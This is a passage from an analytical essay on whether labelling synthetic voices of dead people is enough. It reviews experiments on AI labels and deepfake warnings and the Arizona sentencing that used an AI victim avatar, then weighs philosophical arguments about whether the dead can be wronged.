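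The absence of a label can also mislead. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reviews research documenting confusion about what AI labels mean. Some of this research found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. People apparently assume that if a platform labels AI content, anything without a label must be real. That assumption is often wrong, since platforms labelled between 14 and 67 per cent of test posts.

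It's difficult to estimate how many people understand a label correctly, but the second premise requires listeners both to notice a label and to understand it, so the two rates must be multiplied. If 85 per cent of listeners notice a label, as in the laboratory study, and 85 per cent of those understand it, only about 72 per cent do both, compared with 90 per cent in the original illustration. With a labelling rate of 67 per cent, and nine in ten still passing the third step, about 44 listeners in 100 would be informed and unaffected.

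### Wording, length and repetition

A longer label can explain what the AI did, but people may not read it. Chen and colleagues' students rated the longest of three versions of a label on AI images as the clearest and most informative. However, the students had to look at each label to rate it, and they could find a label clear without understanding it.

Evidence on how much attention people pay to labels is mixed. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of 60 high-school students in Henan, China, in three groups, one of which saw no labels. On news posts, the short label "Image is AI-generated" held students' gaze longer on average than a version that described how the AI had learned and urged caution. The result was reversed on comments by AI bots, where students who could open an extra explanation looked longer at the label. The groups were too small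 for either result to be firm, and a long look could mean that a student was interested or that the label was confusing.

Prajod and colleagues found that people who saw a one-line disclosure spent about 19 per cent longer looking at the page than people who saw a detailed one, even though the detailed one had more text. They think the short version alerted readers to the AI without telling them enough, so readers searched the article for signs of it. That is plausible and fits the interviews, but the measurement covers the whole page and can't show how long anyone looked at the disclosure.

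Most of these readers (22 of 34) preferred the detailed version, while six predicted that people would skip it as they skip cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short label that opens into a longer one. *The Paradox of AI Content Labeling* (Gong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 760 participants in which ambiguous labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did.

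A label for a synthetic voice can be both short and specific. "AI voice, his own words" is only five words long, but it includes whose words are being spoken, which a general AI notice leaves out. It has no room for who gave permission, so that would have to go in the credits or behind a link.

Repeating a label could help or hurt. A second notice reaches people who missed the first, but people also learn to ignore what they see all the time. Participants in the study by Prajod and colleagues expected to pay less attention to long disclosures as they got used to them. The researchers didn't follow people over time to test this, but recommended doing so. The risk is greatest if the same icon appears on every retouched holiday advertisement as well as on synthetic voices of the dead, because web users learned to ignore banners in much the same way.

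### Spoken labels

All the evidence on noticing labels so far comes from people looking at screens. No published experiment seems to have measured how many people notice, remember or understand a spoken disclosure that a voice is synthetic. Yet the European code relies on a spoken disclaimer for audio-only content.

In a survey described in Radio Ink's *Study* (2026), radio listeners heard a clip and then learned whether the voice was human or AI. Most of those who had heard the AI voice said that knowing this didn't change their opinion of the clip. Because everyone was told directly, the survey doesn't show how many would have noticed an announcement on air.

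The closest thing to a test of spoken notices is an attention check that Lavan and colleagues used in their experiments on voices. They inserted spoken instructions among the voices, such as "Please select 7 on the next screen". There were five in each task, and all 150 participants across the three experiments followed every one. So people can catch every spoken message when they are paid to listen to single sentences and the message is the whole clip. A notice at the start of an hour-long podcast competes for attention with traffic or the washing-up, and with everything the presenter says next.

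Spoken notices could work better or worse than written ones. Listeners can't skip a spoken notice by looking at another part of the screen, but it lasts only a few seconds and they can't glance back at it. If the notice comes in the first minute and the union leader's voice in the fortieth, listeners have to remember the notice and connect it to the right voice, whereas viewers can see a caption while the voice is speaking. Spoken notices are also harder to study. Researchers can use eye-tracking to distinguish seeing a label from remembering it, but they can't use it to record what someone heard. If a listener later says there was no notice, they won't know whether she missed it or forgot it.

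The Chinese rules allow a tone or jingle as a label, but people may notice an unusual sound immediately and not know that it means "synthetic voice" until someone teaches them.

Blind users have practical reasons to want audible disclosure. One participant interviewed for *Signals of Provenance* (2025) asked for the disclaimer inside the video because a screen reader might miss a label outside it. Another preferred visual labels because a spoken one would make the video longer. A producer could satisfy both with a brief spoken notice and a caption.

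The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could give people a podcast containing a cloned voice to listen to while cooking or walking. Some would hear a notice at the beginning, and others just before the synthetic passage. Afterwards the researchers would ask whether any voice was artificial, then which one, and then who had written its words. Judging by the experiments with headlines, people would probably get the last question wrong most often.

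## Whether knowing that a voice is synthetic removes its influence

The third premise is that listeners who have noticed, understood and believed a label give the voice no more weight than it deserves. If this is true, members of the dead leader's union who know that a podcast producer wrote his speech last week would treat it like a leaflet by the producer. Hearing it in the leader's voice would make no difference to how they vote.

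Psychologists have reason to doubt that knowing a voice is synthetic removes its influence. Information can continue to affect people's judgement after they have learned and accepted that it is false, an effect psychologists call continued influence. A common explanation is that people build a story from what they hear, and a correction removes part of the story without replacing it. For example, a juror who learns that someone forged a confession still has no other account of who took the money.

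That definition requires the listener to accept the label. A listener who thinks the label is mistaken doesn't test the third premise, because she doesn't believe the voice is synthetic. A good experiment has to separate such listeners from those who believe the label and are influenced by the voice anyway.

### Fabricated confessions

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, for which the researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the first two, American participants watched a one-minute clip, apparently filmed in secret, of a fictional local official named John Carter talking in a bar. Carter admits taking a bribe, laughs about it and says the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

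The researchers made the deepfake by replacing the actor's face with another actor's. For the control group, they covered the incriminating words in the original video with slot machine noise, so participants saw Carter but didn't hear him confess. This provided a baseline that earlier deepfake studies lacked.

Before watching the deepfake, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by a short explanation of the term. Afterwards everyone used a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes) to rate whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake. Zero meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer about Carter's guilt if the only evidence is a fake.

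In the first experiment, the 75 participants who saw the deepfake with the specific warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 from the 100 in the control group. Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, reports that the warned group also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did.

The second experiment divided 275 people into seven groups of between 34 and 48. It added the genuine video and a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos", which made no claim about the clip itself. These were the average ratings:

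| Video | Warning | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession inaudible | None | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 0.27 |
| Deepfake | General | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| Genuine | None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Genuine | General | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Genuine | Specific (false) | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, the deepfake was about as incriminating as the genuine video. It raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. The specific warning removed 1.52 of those points, or a little over 60 per cent. The third premise requires the warning to remove all of them, but 0.91 points remained.

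The general warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much, even though people who read it were no more likely than unwarned viewers to think the video was fake. They seem to have become more cautious about video in general. The warning also lowered the guilt rating for the genuine confession.

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 223 people in Britain and used a largely new story, in which Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, apologises to her followers after someone saw her eating a burger. This time software generated the whole deepfake after training on a three-minute video of the actor. The 50 people who saw the deepfake with the specific warning gave an average rating of 1.04 when asked whether the burger incident had happened, compared with 2.00 for the 60 who saw the genuine video without a warning. There was no control group, so the only baseline for the 1.04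 is the scale's midpoint, "impossible to say". Many participants also doubted the warning, and their average rating for whether the video was a deepfake was only 0.76.

These averages include people who didn't believe the warning, but Clark and Lewandowsky found the same result among participants who said they believed it and knew the video was fake. This is the most direct evidence against the third premise, because it suggests that doubters don't account for the whole remaining effect.

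The evidence isn't conclusive. The warned groups' guilt ratings in the first two experiments were just below 1, or "maybe yes", so few of these participants can have been certain that Carter was guilty. The researchers also acknowledge a problem they call "nested fiction", which is that participants were judging a fictional man from a fake video inside a made-up story. Someone could know the video was fake and still guess that Carter took the bribe in the story, since nothing else happens in it. The same person might be much more careful about judging a real official.

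### A larger test

A follow-up study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), gave participants more background. In it, 1,250 people in Britain read a 399-word briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident, which included a witness's account and a statement about dangerous roads by a local politician, Christian Whittaker. Four groups then watched an AI-generated woman say in a podcast interview that she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. Before watching, two groups read that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake, and therefore the content is likely to be false". A control group read only the briefing.

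The warning again reduced the video's influence without eliminating it. Among people who saw the video, the warning accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in guilt scores, a substantial effect for a couple of sentences of text. Warned viewers' guilt scores were still significantly higher than those of people who had never seen the accusation.

Part of that remaining gap probably comes from the scoring. Half of each person's guilt score came from written answers. A participant who didn't mention Whittaker got the lowest mark, and one who wrote that there were unconfirmed claims about a local politician got a middle mark. The second answer is reasonable from someone who has just watched a probable fake, while the control group had heard no accusation and so had no reason to mention one. The word "likely" also left some chance that the accusation was true.

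This experiment is nevertheless closer to cloned voices, because the software generated the speech as well as the picture. The researchers gave the witness a British accent in one version and an Indian accent in the other. They expected the British participants to trust the British accent more, but the participants found that version less reliable and more likely to be fake. The researchers suggest that flaws in synthetic speech may be easier to hear in a familiar accent. If so, people who knew a dead person's voice well might discount a clone more than strangers would, though nobody has tested this.

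Warnings may also work better when combined with corrections. Spearing and colleagues describe an earlier study of a misleading text written by AI. A general warning that AI systems make errors didn't reduce the text's influence by itself, but a warning followed by a specific correction eliminated it. For a cloned voice, the equivalent would be to tell listeners beforehand that the voice is synthetic and afterwards what the person is known to have said. That goes well beyond an ordinary label, and for many dead people nobody could supply the correction.

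### What labels do to everything else

A label can also change how people judge recordings that don't carry it. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock posts, mostly about politics. Six had genuine news photographs, and six had images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three randomly chosen AI images carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants then said whether the events in each picture had happened.

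Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small but reliable amount. They also slightly increased belief in unlabelled images, by about a fifth as much, which is helpful when the image is genuine but harmful when it is a fake that the platform missed.

These two numbers give a rough idea of how many fakes a platform has to label before labelling does more good than harm. If it labels one fake in six, belief in that one falls by 0.27 and belief in each of the other five rises by about 0.054, or 0.27 in total, so the two effects cancel out. Instagram labels about one in seven, so its labels might do nothing to reduce overall belief in fakes, or might even increase it slightly. The real balance is probably somewhat better, because participants in the experiment saw labels on half of the AI images, and people who rarely see a label are less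 likely to draw conclusions from its absence.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* reports a similar pattern for claims that accompany images. When some AI images were labelled, participants more often believed misleading claims illustrated with human-made images. They also believed true claims less when labelled AI images illustrated them.

A false label can also weaken the influence of a genuine recording. In the second Carter experiment, 38 people saw the real confession after a warning that it was a deepfake, and their average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 for people who saw it without a warning. In the vegan experiment, the false warning convinced hardly anyone, and the drop was too small to be statistically reliable. Dead people can't confirm that a recording is real, so the heirs of a dead politician who said something disgraceful on tape in 1985 could call the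 tape AI-generated, and a label saying so would help them.

Labels and fact-checks also seem to affect beliefs more than feelings. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that fact-checks made people less likely to think fake footage of politicians was real but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. General media-literacy warnings had almost no effect. Most of the negative feeling had faded by the end of the week, however.

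How reassuring this is depends on when people have to act. If the union leader's synthetic speech appears a month before the strike ballot, its emotional effect may have worn off by the time members vote. If the employer or the union plays it at the meeting where members vote, the effect will not have had a week to fade.

### The sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas

In May 2025 an Arizona judge watched an AI recreation of a dead man before sentencing the person who killed him. The recreation included a statement that it was made with AI, so the judge knew what he was watching.

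Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation at a red light in 2021. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) describes the sentencing hearing, where ten people spoke on Pelkey's behalf and the court had nearly 50 written statements. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, spoke last. She said she had been wondering how he would have addressed the court, then played a video of almost four minutes.

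Wales's husband and a business partner had made the avatar from a funeral photograph, a roughly four-and-a-half-minute video of Pelkey, and a script Wales wrote, according to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*. The avatar first introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and added, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives."

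Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI" and told the family that they had allowed Pelkey "to speak from his heart, as you saw it". According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), he also called the video "genuine" and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7. Lang imposed 10.5 and remarked that this was more than the state had requested. It was the longest term he could impose, because the state had alleged no aggravating factors.

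The comparison with 9 years leaves out Horcasitas's other sentence, of more than two years for endangerment. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the two sentences one after the other, but Lang let them run at the same time. The total was therefore shorter than the state had sought, as Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, told Martinson.

Lamm hadn't objected when Wales played the video, so on appeal Horcasitas had to meet the demanding standard of showing fundamental error. He did, and on 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld his conviction but vacated the manslaughter sentence and ordered a new sentencing (*State v. Horcasitas*, 1 CA-CR 25-0191).

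### What the court decided

The headline of *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) attributes the phrase "undue emotional weight" to the court, but the phrase comes from Horcasitas's appeal. He argued that the lifelike recreation had an authority and authenticity that affected the judge psychologically.

The court's reasoning was mostly about who was speaking. In an earlier murder case, Arizona judges had considered photographs of a dead police officer's children at his grave, which came close to being unfairly prejudicial but recorded something that had happened. The court wrote that the AI video instead showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". It said the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief about what Pelkey would have said and his own voice and opinions. The avatar had also called the video "a true representation"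 of who Pelkey was, and after pointing to this claim the court wrote, "No disclaimer could cure that error."

Brown (2026), a technology lawyer, reads the ruling the same way in the summary *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*. The depiction was unreliable because it presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim, and disclosing that the video was artificial didn't change that. The court didn't object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video.

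The state argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother, Pelkey, the video reflected what she believed he would have said, and it matched a statement that he had written and his brother had read to the court. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family also argued that the video clearly credited the words to Wales and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencing.

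Wales accepts the ruling but thinks Lang "is unfairly represented with a soundbite". She told Gault that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once. The opinion quotes several of his remarks about it, so "only once" seems to be wrong. She also said that no jury ever saw the video and that she made it only after the guilty verdict. She doesn't deny that she wanted to sway Lang, and asks whether that isn't what human connection is for. She is prepared to read the avatar's script aloud herself at the new sentencing, and says that "Chris's sentiment does not change".

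### Whether the disclosure failed

The words "No disclaimer could cure that error" support the third premise less directly than they seem to, because the court was applying a rule about what a judge may rely on. Invented testimony is unreliable even if the judge discounts it completely, just as a forged letter is unreliable even if nobody believes it. The court's objection would therefore hold however well disclosure worked on listeners.

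The court's finding about prejudice is more relevant because it concerns the video's effect on the judge. The court concluded that "there is no question it played a role" in the sentence, but said that the record doesn't show precisely how. Even the direction of the effect is unclear, because Lang imposed the maximum available, 10.5 years, after hearing a message of forgiveness that would be expected to shorten the sentence. He had also pointed out that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. Lamm thinks that the video cancelled out points in his client's favour, such as his remorse and clean record. Lang may equally have been responding to the ten people who spoke in person, or to the facts of the shooting, so nobody can say whether he would have imposed the same sentence without the video.

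The judge's remarks are better evidence than the number. The phrase "as you saw it" suggests he understood that the family had supplied the words. Yet he then spoke of Pelkey's own "obvious forgiveness". Wales told Martinson that she had chosen not to have the avatar forgive Horcasitas, her brother's killer. She had it say only that Pelkey believed in forgiveness, because forgiving Horcasitas was a choice Pelkey would have had to make for himself. So the judge knew that the speaker was artificial and still credited Pelkey with an act of forgiveness that was not in the script.

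A defender of disclosure could reasonably reply that this disclosure was muddled, because the avatar said it was an AI recreation and then claimed to be a true representation of Pelkey. A caption such as "Stacey Wales wrote these words" might have reminded Judge Lang that she was the author. Lang could also have concluded that Pelkey was forgiving if Wales had read the script herself, since it says he believed in forgiveness and could have been friends with his killer. The case involves only one judge and has no control group.

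The case counts against the idea that trained, well-informed listeners are safe from a synthetic voice's influence. When the video first made the news, Maura Grossman, a professor who studies AI in legal cases, told NPR that its impact was more limited because it was shown to a judge, not a jury. The appeal court later found that the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair.

Gault reports that the same judge will sentence Horcasitas again. At the new hearing, the judge will have to set aside a video that he loved, something the warned participants in the Carter experiments mostly failed to do.

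### From fictional confessions to voices of the dead

None of these experiments used a dead person's voice, and none used audio alone. In the two Carter experiments, the software changed only the face, so the speech presumably came from a human actor. But the control group differed mainly in not hearing the confession, so much of the influence probably came from the words, which audio alone can deliver just as well.

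The warnings were also stronger than most real labels. They appeared immediately before the video, with a definition of a deepfake. In the Whittaker experiment, they stayed on screen for at least five seconds and stated that the content was probably false. A label reading "AI-generated" doesn't indicate whether the content is true. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate what a label on a dead person's voice would achieve.

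The listener's relationship to the speaker could strengthen or weaken the voice's influence. Participants had never heard of John Carter, so they had no prior knowledge to weigh against his confession. People who followed the union leader for twenty years know what he thought about strikes and might dismiss a speech that contradicted it. But they may also trust him, which would make them more likely to believe a speech that sounds like something he would say. The most dangerous clone is probably one that changes his views only slightly, in a way that suits whoever made it.

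The dead also cannot correct the record themselves. When a fake video in 2022 appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender, he dismissed it himself as a "childish provocation", as Clark and Lewandowsky recall. Nobody can do that for a dead person with the same authority. And a synthetic voice of a dead person often expresses an opinion or a feeling, where there is no fact to check. No investigation can show whether Pelkey would have forgiven Horcasitas, in the way that one might show who really took the bribe. If people give up false information more easily when they have something to replace it with, invented opinions attributed to the dead may be especially hard to correct.

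Jennifer Sellitti, New Jersey's top public defender, told Martinson that trauma can change people's lifelong views, so what a man believed before he was shot is a poor guide to what he would say afterwards. She thought the avatar could instead have read something Pelkey had written about forgiveness.

That suggestion reveals a problem with the third premise. Removing all of the influence is the right goal for a fabricated confession, but it would be a mistake for Bourdain's email in *Roadrunner*, because he wrote every word of it. In the email's case, listeners should ignore the impression that he spoke the words aloud and whatever his tone of voice seems to reveal. They can only do this if they know who wrote the words, so a label that only identifies the voice as AI-generated leaves them guessing how much to discount.

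### A rough estimate

The estimate multiplies the share of synthetic content that carries a label, the share of people who notice the label, and the share of those people who correct their judgement. The original illustration used guesses of nine in ten, which figures from the audits and experiments can replace.

The best platforms in Indicator's March 2026 audit labelled 67 per cent of test posts. In the small laboratory study by Prajod and colleagues, 85 per cent of readers noticed and read an AI disclosure. The specific warning in the second Carter experiment removed about 60 per cent of the deepfake's effect. Multiplying these rates (0.67 × 0.85 × 0.60) gives 0.34, so about 34 in 100 listeners to a synthetic voice would judge as they should. At TikTok's labelling rate of about a third, the figure is 17, and at Instagram's 14 per cent it is 7.

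These numbers are illustrative. They come from research on images, news articles and a fictional bribe, and combining them requires the three steps to be independent. The 60 per cent is an average reduction in influence, and treating it as a share of people overstates how well disclosure works, since Clark and Lewandowsky report that most warned participants still relied on the video. If only half had corrected their judgement, the 34 would fall to about 28. The calculation has no separate step for understanding the label because the warned group already included people who misunderstood or doubted the warning.

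The estimate is more useful for showing which improvements would help. If platforms labelled every synthetic voice, the figure would rise from 34 to 51. If every listener also noticed the label, it would reach 60, the most that better coverage and placement could achieve. Labels that identify who wrote the words might raise it further, but nobody has measured by how much. At Horcasitas's sentencing, the avatar announced that it was AI and the judge heard it, so better coverage or placement would not have helped.

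## Whether a dead person can be wronged

The fourth premise is that misleading the audience is the only wrong at stake. Real cases can't test this cleanly, because in every one some listeners may miss the label or give the voice too much weight, and people who dislike a synthetic voice may be objecting only to those failures. In a thought experiment, we can remove the failures and see whether any objection remains.

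### A recruiting clip with a perfect label

Suppose an American schoolteacher goes to prison in 1968 rather than fight in Vietnam. He speaks at peace rallies for the next forty years and dies in 2015, leaving no family. In 2026 an army recruiting office clones his voice from recordings of the rallies and uses it in a video urging young people to enlist. A caption stays on screen throughout: "AI voice. The army wrote these words. This man was a pacifist and never agreed to this." Every viewer reads, understands and believes the caption. The army gains only attention, and nobody becomes more likely to enlist because of whose voice it is.

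The first three premises are therefore true by stipulation. If the fourth is also true, nobody has grounds to complain about the video. Many people will feel that somebody does, but it's hard to say who, because the obvious candidate is the person whose voice was synthesized, and that person has been dead for eleven years.

### No subject, no harm

The oldest argument that the pacifist has no complaint comes from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, who died in 270 BC. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he argues that death is nothing to us because "good and evil imply awareness" and death ends all awareness. The letter's most famous line is "when death is come, we are not". The letter survives in *Vitae philosophorum*, an ancient collection of philosophers' lives.

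Epicurus was writing about death itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his reasoning step by step, and much the same steps apply to anything that happens afterwards:

1. Only a painful experience is bad for a person in itself.
2. Anything else is bad for a person only if it causes painful experiences.
3. People stop existing when they die, so the dead have no experiences.
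4. Nothing that happens after a death can change the experiences the person had while alive.
5. Therefore nothing that happens after a death is bad for the person who died.

The pacifist never heard the video and never will, so on this argument it is no worse for him than silence. Anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the first four steps. Believers in an afterlife can reject the third. Hardly anyone rejects the fourth, since that would mean the army could retroactively make an afternoon in 1975 worse. Most critics dispute the two claims about experience.

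The conclusion is also too narrow for a defender of disclosure, because it covers only harm, and people can wrong someone without harming them. A lodger who reads his landlady's diary, puts it back and never mentions it has wronged her, even if it never affects her life. To conclude that the video doesn't wrong him because it doesn't harm him, a defender also has to claim that the dead can be wronged only by being harmed.

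### Interests that outlast a life

Thomas Nagel, in his 1970 essay "Death", rejected the idea that only experiences can be bad for people. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, and that it would be just as bad if they never found out. Anyone who would prefer faithful friends to friends whose betrayals are never discovered already agrees with him about the living. Nagel also described breaking a promise to a dying man as "an injury to the dead man".

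Joel Feinberg argued that a person's interests can be harmed after death. He imagined someone spreading lies about him to hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, without his ever hearing of it or being affected by it. He thought this would plainly damage his interest in having a good name. He then asked why he should have to know about such damage after death if he didn't have to know about it while alive.

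An obvious difference between a living victim and a dead one is that the dead one no longer exists. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, a paper on the privacy of dead patients, calls this the problem of the missing subject. Even if people can be harmed without feeling it, the interest that the harm defeats has to belong to someone.

Feinberg and George Pitcher replied that the victim is the person who was once alive. *How to conceive the dignity of the dead* explains that they distinguished between describing a dead person as the remains "mouldering, perhaps, in a grave" and as the living person of earlier years. Nobody can harm the remains, but while alive, the pacifist wanted never to help an army, and the video makes it true that this wish would fail. In Pitcher's version, the harm occurs during the years when he held that wish, so in 1975 his life was already going slightly worse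 than he knew.

Pitcher denied that this is backwards causation, although it sounds like it. He pointed out that if the world ended under the president after Ronald Reagan, it would already be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president, and nothing would have travelled back in time to make it true. Similarly, if an engineer spends 1975 building a dam with a hidden flaw, her project is failing that year, even if the dam bursts after her death.

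Ernest Partridge disagreed, writing in 1981 that after death "no events can alter a moment of a person's life". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also argued that an event can harm people by thwarting a desire only while they still have it. Derek Parfit's answer was that only some desires are conditional on the person still having them. Someone who wants ice cream this evening doesn't care about getting it if the craving passes by then. The pacifist's wish not to recruit soldiers wasn't conditional in this way, and he would presumably have objected strongly to the idea that it ended when he died.

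Partridge accepted that the remote lies are no different from lies about the dead, and concluded that neither does any harm. He thought people resist this conclusion because they can't really believe the stipulation that the lies will never reach the victim. He thought they also attribute their own view of the lies to a victim who knows nothing about them. Joan Callahan similarly argued in *On Harming the Dead* (1987) that people picture the dead as they were when alive, and sympathise with someone who is no longer there. She thought considerations other than harm to the dead could explain any real duties, such as carrying out a will.

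Both diagnoses fit the recruiting video well. A reader who feels that it wrongs the pacifist may be imagining him watching it, or may suspect that a teenager will ignore the caption and enlist, although the example rules out both. This is a good reason to distrust the strength of the feeling, but it doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken, since people also object to secret betrayals when they understand the facts.

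Partridge nevertheless thought it wrong to slander the dead or break promises to them. People can imagine and care about the world after their death, and they make wills and exchange promises on that basis. (Epicurus himself left a will that provided for a yearly celebration of his birthday.) Everyone who relies on such arrangements has a reason to honour other people's. On this view the wrong is real even though the dead suffer no harm. Taylor, in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, goes further and argues that nobody can harm or wrong the dead.

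### Which interest the video defeats

If the dead do have interests, we still need to know which of them a synthetic voice harms. The most obvious is reputation, and the caption protects most of it. Viewers learn that the man was a pacifist, which some of them didn't know, and nobody thinks he changed his mind. But the caption can't prevent damage by association. If the video runs for a year, people may remember him mainly as the pacifist in the army advertisement.

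Privacy doesn't explain the objection either, because he made the speeches in public and the video reveals nothing about him. Privacy would matter more if the army had used his voicemails. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might accept their family reading their diary after their death but not an AI using it to generate new statements in their name. An objection to the family reading it would be about who learns their secrets, but the objection to the AI would remain even if the diary contained none.

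The remaining interest is in not being made to speak. The dead pacifist is not literally made to speak, since software produces the sound. But he had used his voice to refuse to fight, and then for forty years to persuade others to refuse, so he had reason to care that nobody would use it to ask people to fight. Spitale and Germani cite a warning about digital "puppetry", in which a user makes a simulation of a dead person say things the person would never have agreed to.

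The pacifist's interest is in not having his voice used to say things he spent his life opposing. He would have little to complain about if the army's clone announced only a museum's opening hours. If an unknown actor read the recruiting script in the actor's own voice, the pacifist would have hated the message, but it would have had nothing to do with him.

A distinction from medical ethics helps explain why the words matter so much. *Why whole body gestational donation must be rejected*, an article about brain-dead patients, uses Michael Nair-Collins's term "investment interests" for the long-term projects and commitments that give a life its meaning. The schoolteacher's pacifism was an interest of this kind. A preference for tea over coffee was not, so it would be difficult to argue that a labelled clip in which he praised coffee wronged him.

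Real cases fall in between. After its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, died, the Chinese technology company SenseTime had a digital clone of him deliver a speech. He might well have been happy to speak for SenseTime, so the clone probably didn't go against any commitment of his. The synthetic Nixon film is similar, because Nixon's own staff had prepared the speech for him to give.

### Identity and digital remains

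Some philosophers think the voice itself deserves protection, whatever words someone puts in it. Leuenberger (2025), in *The Role of the Voice for Identity and Implications for Voice Cloning*, argues that cloning carries a risk beyond fraud, blackmail and financial loss, because a voice is connected to several aspects of a person's identity. The connection was unusually close for the pacifist, who did his life's work by talking. His voice identified him to friends on the telephone and to strangers at rallies.

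That doesn't make the clone part of him. Karpus and Strasser build on Parfit's work on personal identity to suggest that a digital replica could sometimes count as a genuine extension of a person. They focus partly on psychological connectedness, the links of memory, intention and character between a person's earlier and later selves. The recruiting video has none of these links to the pacifist, because a recruiter supplied every thought in it. Anyone arguing from identity has to argue that the army misused something that identified him, as it might misuse his signature.

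The copy may not be faithful, either. *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer* (2026) reports in its abstract that human raters found that widely used cloning models made voices sound more authoritative, warmer and more like customer service than the originals. The recruiting video might therefore make a hesitant speaker sound commanding. A caption about who wrote the words wouldn't correct this impression, though a longer caption could.

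Arguments from dignity start from what the dead leave behind. In *An ethical framework for the digital afterlife industry* (2018), Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi compare a dead person's data to a corpse. They use museums' ethical rules on human remains as a model and argue that companies shouldn't treat digital remains merely as a means to profit. The idea draws heavily on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat others merely as means. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death* applies the same idea to researchers who breach a dead patient's privacy for their own ends.

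Suppose the recruiting office had obtained the pacifist's skeleton, dressed it in uniform and stood it in the window with an accurate sign. Nobody would be misled, but nearly everyone would think it disgraceful. If an accurate sign doesn't excuse displaying the skeleton, it's not clear why an accurate caption should excuse using the voice.

The comparison is imperfect because his skeleton was part of him and there is only one, whereas the peace movement still has its tapes however often the army copies them. Treating every recording as a kind of corpse would also make trouble for biographers, who routinely use dead people's letters for their own purposes. Calling a recording "remains" also doesn't show that anyone has been wronged. *Ethics and metaphysics of cadaveric organ conscription for transplantation* reports general agreement that a corpse can't be harmed or wronged, and the same is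 surely true of a sound file. The dignity argument works best as a rule about how living people should behave. We can then use it to condemn the army without settling the dispute between Feinberg and Partridge.

### A right to be left dead

Bartholomew (2024), a legal scholar, argues in *A Right to Be Left Dead* that people should have a narrow right against digital reanimation. Bartholomew considers dignity, consumer protection and property as possible grounds for this right, and finds that death affects each differently.

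Of the reasons for legal protection, dignity weakens most after death. The dead feel no embarrassment, and relatives' distress usually fades. The living also need to be able to revise their opinion of presidents and pop stars as new evidence appears, which they couldn't do if the law protected reputations forever. Consumer protection remains a much stronger reason, because an advertisement with a digitally recreated star can still mislead buyers about who endorsed the product. But a disclosure like the pacifist's caption would address that deception.

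Bartholomew therefore prefers to treat the right as property that lasts for a limited time and takes account of instructions people leave before they die. The right would also cover only people who had exploited their identity commercially while alive. The schoolteacher never sold his voice, so he would probably get no protection, although his case is about as strong as such cases get. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead* objects to this kind of limit in existing and proposed laws, and asks why people should lose protection because they weren't successful performers.

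The objection seems right if the purpose is to protect the dead person's commitments, which have nothing to do with market value. It's weaker if the purpose is to stop others from taking the profits of the person's career. Bartholomew has good reasons for choosing a property right, which gives courts familiar rules and leaves more room for free speech. But that right doesn't address what is most troubling about the recruiting video.

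### Novelists, satirists and impressionists

Defenders of disclosure can point out that writers have put words in the mouths of the dead since the earliest histories. Thucydides admitted that he had his speakers say what he thought each occasion called for. Shakespeare turned Richard III into a gloating murderer, which probably harmed Richard's reputation more than any captioned video could. A novelist today could have the pacifist enlist, and a comedian could imitate him shouting at recruits.

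Few people think that all this wrongs the dead, and a principle that condemned it would be hard to accept. People use novels and satire, among other things, to argue with the dead. Anyone who thinks that the pacifist was a fool, and that others suffered for his principles, should be free to make fun of him. If the fourth premise is false merely because nobody should make the dead say what they didn't believe, then most historical fiction is objectionable too.

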